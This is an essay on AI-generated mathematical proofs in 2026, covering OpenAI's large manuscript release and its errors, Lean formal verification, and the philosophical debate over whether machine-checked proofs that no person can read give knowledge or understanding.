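The results with complete Lean proofs are a small, well-tested part of what AI systems produced that autumn. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, put the number with Lean proofs at 162, fewer than one in four. Counting only the main result of each family raises the share to about 42 per cent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

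The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. The misplaced minus sign had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. It is unclear whether any of the seventeen had a Lean proof. The three withdrawn ones probably did not, at least for their main results, because OpenAI could have relied on a formal proof to repair the written argument. This reasoning does not apply to the other fourteen, because a manuscript with a valid Lean proof can still need corrections, as the Navier–Stokes paper shows.

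Seventeen out of 722 is about 2.4 per cent, but that counts only what OpenAI had corrected after a day. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Finding the errors will take a while. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven that seemed relevant to him, only one of which had a formal proof.

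Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. This would have been easy for the company and given readers a reason to start with those. Errors in the other manuscripts can spread, as the sign error did, if people or AI systems build on that work before anyone has checked it.

### How often unchecked proofs are wrong

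The First Proof project provides the most careful evidence on AI proofs checked only by people. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could try the ten problems, but the organisers did not officially verify the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

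For the second round, the organisers ran four publicly available systems and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports the results, which came out on 10 June. The best system, from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, had three chatbots review and improve each answer and still solved only six of the ten problems. Three of the problems went unsolved by all four systems. In some of these cases the general approach was right but the system did not get through all the details. Lean would reject such a proof, but a reader can easily miss the gap.

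First Proof's four failures in ten cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's seventeen corrections in 722. First Proof counted every problem, including those a system could not solve, but OpenAI chose what to publish after posing about 4,000 problems to a newer model. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help readers judge how often the model's apparent successes are real.

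The audit by Bodla and Yang counted proofs that passed a weak test but failed a stronger one, and found 19 such proofs out of 44. Anyone who describes a proof as "verified in Lean" should therefore say whether someone checked the list of axioms and compared the theorem statement with a trusted version.

### New rules for publishing

Some mathematicians now wait for Lean to check their proofs before they announce results. In early September Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Alpöge on the equations of fluid flow, published three results with Lean proofs but withheld a fourth because its Lean check had not finished. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, describes this as part of a wider change. Researchers can use a Lean proof as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow.

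Conferences have a different problem, because they must decide which papers deserve attention. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), by the programme committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the conference's experimental rules for 2027, authors may submit at most five papers, which appear publicly under their names, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November, so the five-paper limit evidently does not solve the problem of volume. The video tests whether an author can explain the paper, which a formal proof does not do.

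OpenAI initially kept the proof of another result secret. On 26 October it said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. They published it about a month later, after complaints. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post, notes that the committee's assessments mainly compare the Lean code with the written claims. OpenAI had described part of the material as a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles, but according to the post it contains no Higgs field, an essential part of that model. A correct formal proof cannot settle whether the theorem describes the physics it is supposed to describe.

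### Should a formal proof be enough?

One reason to accept a formal proof as sufficient is that proofs written and checked by people can be unreliable. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that it can be given consistent coordinates using complex numbers. An influential paper from 1996 had claimed the opposite. Alpöge's own paper was so badly written that experts expected checking it to take a long time, but Quanta Magazine reports that a formal proof of a version of the statement soon made the community confident that it was true. The Lean code was therefore more useful than either paper to people who needed to know the answer.

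Referees are also in short supply. Gusev and Bernal Neira had AI agents produce research in several fields for a few weeks, and estimate that reviewing all of it would take them months. They point out that peer review normally assumes the author has already checked the work, but this is no longer true when one person can generate more than they can read. If software checks the proofs, referees can spend their time on the statements and on whether the results matter.

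Bastounis and colleagues reply that a paper with a Lean proof needs the same peer review as one without, since its lemmas and arguments may be wrong even if its main theorem is right. Another reason for review is to check that papers credit earlier work. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August, OpenAI presented ten results with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. DeMillo and Lipton object more fundamentally that a proof nobody can read does not do what mathematicians need it to do.

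These objections are good reasons not to publish a paper based on its Lean code alone, but much weaker reasons to doubt a theorem whose statement experts have checked and whose proof several kernels have accepted. Journals could record the theorem as proved once the formal check is complete, and review the written explanation separately at a normal pace. Referees could then say that a paper is unclear or gives too little credit without also having to vouch for the truth of its result.

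The Clay Mathematics Institute has not adopted such a separation. It still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved the day after the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute has not decided whether Alpöge will receive the money.

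## Whether a proof no person can read gives knowledge or understanding

In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by "proof", because nobody had read, or could read, the computer's part of the argument. He did not doubt the theorem itself. People who now accept the Riemann hypothesis because several kernels accepted its Lean proof are in much the same position as the mathematicians he wrote about.

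### Tymoczko's argument

Knowledge is a priori if it rests on reasoning alone, and empirical if it depends on observation or experiment. Philosophers have usually counted mathematics as a priori, because people learn its theorems by following proofs. According to *Revisiting “The New 4CT Problem”* (2024), earlier opponents of this view, such as John Stuart Mill and W. V. Quine, typically had general philosophical reasons for rejecting it. Tymoczko started from a piece of mathematics. His argument, as Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct it in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, runs roughly as follows:

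1. A proof in the traditional sense is convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and grasp it as a whole.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalisable but not surveyable, because nobody could work through the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill this gap by trusting the computer, and their trust depends on observed facts about machines and programs.
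4. Accepting the theorem therefore brings an experiment into mathematics. People know the theorem only empirically, and "proof" has taken on a new sense.

If he was right, a theorem can be wrong in the same way as a physicist's measurement, and mathematicians can no longer claim a special kind of certainty.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for checking every step and sometimes for seeing the whole at a glance. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can check each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is not locally surveyable, but it is globally surveyable because anyone who has followed Kempe's plan can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem. The Riemann proof,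 released as Lean code with only a short note, was at first neither locally nor globally surveyable for most readers.

### Three places to attack it

Paul Teller rejected the first premise in 1980. He argued that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof too complicated for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Womack's *The Crucial Role of Proof* (1993) defends a similar position and adds that being formalisable often conflicts with being surveyable. For example, the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with every step written out, is 13 million lines long.

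Teller's reply preserves the old meaning of "proof", but someone who has not read a proof still needs a reason to believe that it is one. Teller does not refute Tymoczko's third premise, which is about that reason.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, agreed with Tymoczko that trust in a computer is empirical, but argued that mathematics had depended on this kind of trust for centuries. A long calculation convinces people only if they believe it contains no slips, and that belief is empirical whether a person or a machine did the work. Everyone who used William Shanks's 707 decimal places of π, for example, relied on his care in copying, and his digits were wrong from the 528th place on.

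Swart (1980) thought it reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people reach them, and proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Stuart Shanker concluded in 1987 that the four-colour theorem had only an empirical solution, not a proof. Secco and Pereira answer that the published description of the program gives the rule for producing every case, so someone who followed that rule by hand would be calculating rather than experimenting.

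In 2008 the logician Dag Prawitz took an intermediate position. He agreed with Tymoczko that people know such a theorem only empirically, but pointed out that a computer's report can deserve more trust than a person's. The history of the four-colour theorem supports him. Kempe's proof was short and readable, yet people accepted it for eleven years before finding that it was wrong. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's story about an early talk on the computer proof, which Haken's son gave at Berkeley. Listeners over forty could not believe a proof done by computer, while younger ones distrusted its 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger listeners had good reason to worry, because people later found several small errors in the part done by hand.

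### Trusting a computer and trusting a person

Tyler Burge, a philosopher at UCLA, attacked the third premise in 1998. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain his argument by comparing computers with memory. Suppose a mathematician needs a lemma in the afternoon and remembers proving it that morning. She does not test her memory first, and her paper will not include a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a specific reason to doubt it, and that her knowledge of the theorem is still a priori.

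Burge extends this entitlement to other people's words and to computers that carry out reasoning their users understand. It does not extend to thermometers, because taking a temperature involves more than reasoning. Engineers must test a computer before anyone can use it this way, but he thinks their tests only establish that the machine can do the reasoning, and that the grounds for the theorem are the mathematics itself.

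The entitlement ends when there is a reason for doubt. Before October 1994, a Pentium user who had not heard of the division bug was entitled to believe the chip's quotients, including the wrong ones. Once the bug was public, the same user needed to test the chip. Likewise, after the soundness bugs of summer 2026, a sensible person would not rely on a single kernel to check a proof supplied by an AI system. Burge and Tymoczko would therefore give much the same practical advice, even though they disagree about what to call the resulting knowledge.

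John Hardwig's 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence* makes the four-colour case look less unusual. Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how their colleagues got particular numbers in it. He concluded that either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any single member. Most of what anyone knows about science similarly depends on evidence that other people hold. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, describes hearing Haken lecture at Yale soon after the proof appeared, and he believes the theorem without having checked the proof himself.

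Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not use a computer, but few people have read all 129 pages, and it depends on thousands of pages of earlier work. If a proof is surveyable only when one person has gone through everything it depends on, Wiles's proof probably isn't surveyable either, and Tymoczko was wrong to blame computers. Hardwig's argument narrows the difference between Wiles's proof and the four-colour proof, but a difference remains under a weaker standard, which requires only that competent people have read each part. Wiles's proof can meet that standard, but the four-colour proof cannot, because nobody has read the individual cases.

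Relying on experts did not work perfectly in this case either. The American topologist William Thurston used Wiles's proof as an example of how mathematicians come to believe a result. *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, quotes him as saying that the experts quickly accepted the proof for its high-level ideas, "long before details could be checked". When Thurston's essay came out in April 1994, Wiles had not yet repaired the gap. The experts were right about the theorem and the approach, but anyone who said in July 1993 that Fermat's Last Theorem had a complete proof was mistaken.

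In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) observes that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks, "So, how about trusting some software?" People and software can be checked in different ways. A reviewer could ask Wiles about a step that looked wrong, and his failure to answer exposed the gap. Anyone can check a kernel's result by running it again, reading its source code or trying the proof on another kernel, although they can't ask the kernel to explain a step.

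### Opaque provers and transparent checkers

Burge's entitlement covers only computers whose reasoning people understand, so it does not cover a language model. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. The process is essentially opaque if the limits of human minds make it impossible for the person to know all of this. Opacity is relative to the person, so a kernel may be much more opaque to a number theorist than to the programmer who wrote it.

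Duede and Davey apply this to AI. They imagine a neural network that has learned to recognise maps that can be coloured with four colours. It has never been wrong in a test, and it approves every case in the four-colour proof. This would be strong evidence for the theorem, of the kind a good track record provides, but they deny that it would give mathematical knowledge, because nobody can say what procedure the network follows. Burge says the same about a mathematical genius whose explanations no one understands.

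Sometimes people can check a machine's output themselves. In one of Duede and Davey's examples, a language model wrote programs to search for large "cap sets" in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. One program found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. For any two points, exactly one other point would break the rule, so checking the set means confirming that this point is absent for each of the 130,816 pairs. Duede and Davey consider this easy for a person, though most people would write a short program to do it.

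For a proof too long for anyone to check, they propose a program that goes through it as a person would, so that its users can say at any moment which inference it is testing and by which rule. They argue that if this checker reports no errors, its users know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true, even if the prover is opaque and the proof is unreadable.

This is the best philosophical account of why a Lean proof by an AI system deserves more trust than the system's claim that a theorem is true, but real kernels are less transparent than the checker it describes. Lean's kernel takes shortcuts to save time, and some of these have caused soundness bugs. Most mathematicians have never read the kernel's code and accept on other people's authority that it follows the rules. Even when they accept a computer-checked theorem, most of them therefore rely partly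 on trust in other people, as Hardwig described.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians become confident in a theorem only as people read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, generalise it and use it in other work, because an error is likely to show up along the way. A proof that a computer program is correct would be thousands of lines of tedious detail that nobody would want to read. It would never go through this process, so they concluded that it could not give anyone much confidence in the program.

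One of their own examples shows how the process can stall. American and Japanese topologists had published contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had a strong reason to find a mistake in the other's work, but neither could. Mathematicians came to favour the American result only after other people produced a third proof. Careful reading had failed to find the mistake, so they had to rely on a separate calculation, as D. F. Ferguson did with π.

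De Millo and Lipton restated the argument in November 2026, in response to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. They now make three objections to machine-checked proof, under the headings of specification, regress and utility.

**Specification.** DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula, under which the number of corners of a solid with flat faces, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had not thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excluded them. DeMillo and Lipton expect formal statements of open problems to contain similar unnoticed mistakes, and audits of existing formal statements suggest they are right.

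They go too far when they predict that attempts to prove "truly interesting theorems" in this way will always fail. Lean had accepted a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem three months earlier. Formalisation would also have helped with Euler's formula. Anyone who tried to prove it in Lean would first have had to define a polyhedron, and if the definition had included the picture frame, no proof could have succeeded. People still have to judge which definition is worth studying, because Lean cannot do that for them.

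Using a program to check proofs starts a regress, because someone must then check the program. To accept one of OpenAI's Lean proofs, a person must trust Lean's kernel, the kernel's compiler and the operating system. DeMillo and Lipton's list of what a person must trust includes the language model's reasoning and the step that turned its output into Lean code. Neither belongs there, because the kernel checks the finished proof in the same way whatever produced it.

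DeMillo and Lipton cite the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture as evidence. They attribute its acceptance by both Lean's kernel and nanoda to "shared architectural blind spots". According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, however, the cause was two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The September bug, which let a false proof past both checkers, would have been a better example.

They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one false lemma enters a shared library and makes every statement provable. They are right that a false lemma would have this effect, but the damage need not last, because anyone can recheck the whole library with a repaired kernel. The traditional literature has no comparable test. When the 1996 paper on the six-dimensional sphere turned out to be wrong, nobody could recheck all of geometry by machine to find out which results depended on it.

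DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof is, even if the statement is right and the kernel is flawless. They say it conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified", and that its value is close to zero if a graduate student cannot learn a new way of thinking from it. They also see little use in learning that a famous conjecture is true, since results that begin "if the conjecture holds" are valid either way.

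But people can do more with a result once they know that the "if" is satisfied. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is 10^30, the formula gives about 1.47 × 10^28 primes, and the bound on the error is about 2.7 × 10^15, or roughly one part in five trillion. Nobody could count that many primes. A person who wants the figure can now rely on it without reading a line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

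The objection was originally aimed at software in 1979, but that is where it is weakest. Hardly anyone reads the proofs behind the seL4 microkernel, yet the work on them exposed many defects that testing had missed. People reviewing a proof are good at noticing when a statement does not mean what its author intended, but poor at finding one wrong step among a million routine ones. A proof assistant's kernel, the program that checks each step, is good at catching the wrong step but poor at detecting a misstated claim.

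### Understanding why a theorem holds

DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger when the purpose of a proof is to give people ideas. A person can know that a theorem is true, know that a proof of it exists, or understand why it holds, and can do some of these without the others. A few random tests of the determinant in Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture leave little doubt that it is −2 everywhere, but they are not a proof. A successful check in Lean shows that a proof exists, and someone who accepts the axioms can conclude that the theorem is true. Neither the tests nor the check helps a person understand why the result holds.

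The sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is a small example of the difference. Lean's kernel can add them up and confirm that the total is 500,500. A person can also pair 1 with 1,000, 2 with 999 and so on, which makes 500 pairs that each add up to 1,001. Both methods prove the same equation, but only the pairing shows why the total is 500,500. Someone who has seen the pairing can tell at once that the numbers up to 2,000 add up to 1,000 × 2,001, or 2,001,000, while the kernel would have to start the addition again.

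People can also understand a lot before they have a proof. In 1993 the experts understood Wiles's strategy while his proof still had a gap. Thurston's work on the shapes of three-dimensional spaces was a similar case. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes it as a grand insight with a proof he never fully published and hints too sparse to complete it. Jaffe and Quinn used it as an example in an article criticizing speculative mathematics. Thurston wrote *On proof and progress in mathematics* in reply, so he had a personal stake in its argument that there is more to mathematics than finished proofs.

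In that essay Thurston describes human understanding as what mathematicians produce. He thought the argument over the four-colour proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and showed that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result. This is not quite fair to the doubters, some of whom seriously worried about computer errors. But Georges Gonthier's formal proof dealt with those worries in 2005, and mathematicians kept looking for a more illuminating proof, as one would expect if Thurston was right.

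Jaffe and Quinn objected that Thurston was describing the sort of understanding a teacher might want to instil, and that he had drawn attention away from "truth in advertising", the need for published work to make clear what its authors have proved. Their complaint applies equally to some AI-written papers. A reader of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October might have learned something from their ideas, but would have believed results that had no valid proof.

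Terence Tao develops Thurston's view for a time when proofs are plentiful. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that solving as many problems as possible is not enough. The solutions also have to be correct, people have to be able to follow them, and other mathematicians have to absorb them into their own work. The important ones should eventually reach textbooks, with the best available proof in place of the first one. For a long time, progress on one of these goals usually meant progress on the others, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually learned something worth passing on. Tao expects AI to change this by producing proofs faster than people can absorb them.

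Better AI writing may not solve this. Tao says that in a paper by a person, the awkward passages tend to show where the author struggled, so readers know to slow down there. He reproduces a page by the Belgian mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes that Tao wrote when he was young, and says that struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought. A very smooth text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

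Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear talk on it to experts, and that mathematicians should regard a proof nobody can explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". DeMillo and Lipton suggest a similar test, in which AI companies would send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to defend a result and answer questions. The Riemann proof would probably have failed such a test at first, since Alpöge said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics in it. Tao's proposal is a sensible rule about what deserves publication and credit. But "incomplete" is a confusing word for a proof nobody can explain, because it usually means that a step is missing. The Riemann proof had no missing steps, but it lacked readers who understood it.

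The number theorist Michael Harris goes further in *Replies to my fan mail*, a 2022 post in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner. He values mathematics for a kind of understanding that he says the market cannot price, though he admits he has no right to speak for all mathematicians. Formalisation bored him, and he called it a marginal concern in the profession, which is no longer true now that some mathematicians wait for Lean to check a theorem before they announce it. His remarks about definitions have held up better. He quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who cared most about definitions and once took years to find the right one. Harris calls writing down a definition a creative act and the decision to adopt it a social one. A proof assistant's kernel does not check whether a definition is useful.

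### Checking first and understanding later

Tao, who warns about unexplained proofs, has also done much to promote machine checking. From 2009 he took part in the Polymath projects, in which dozens of people worked on a problem in the comments of a blog. Someone had to check every contribution for mistakes, which limited the size of a project.

Lean removed that limit. In November 2023 Tao and three colleagues proved a conjecture about sets of numbers whose sums often coincide, and he invited volunteers to help formalise the proof. Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that the project used lemmas of about five lines, where a lemma in an ordinary paper might have twenty, so that many people could each contribute a little. By the end of the month Tao was writing hardly any of the code and mostly looking for tasks for people. One volunteer finished a task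 46 minutes after Tao posted it. Tao did not have to check the volunteers' proofs, so he could spend his time on how the argument fitted together.

In *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad argues that mathematicians should take charge of AI tools and use them to do the mathematics they already love, but better. Someone who knows that a theorem is true can look for the reason without worrying that there is none.

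Mathematicians have already built on AI-written proofs. They soon explained the geometry behind Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Riemann proof shrank to a small fraction of its original length within a week. When an AI system can shorten and reorganise a proof, it may not matter much that the first version was unreadable.

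Fifty years after the four-colour theorem was first proved, every known proof still needs a computer. Quanta Magazine reports that the latest proof has nonetheless given mathematicians important new insights into graphs. But some theorems may have no short proof, and then people will have to settle for understanding the plan of the proof and leave the cases to a machine.

Someone also has to want to simplify the proof. DeMillo and Lipton report that Tao warned in October 2026 that undigested machine solutions discourage people from exploring a problem in other ways. Mathematicians have often returned to settled questions. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others had proved it, and the profession admired them for it. But young mathematicians need jobs, and hiring committees have tended to reward whoever solves a problem first.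 Tao wants committees to give less weight to being first and more to explaining, refereeing and rewriting other people's proofs.
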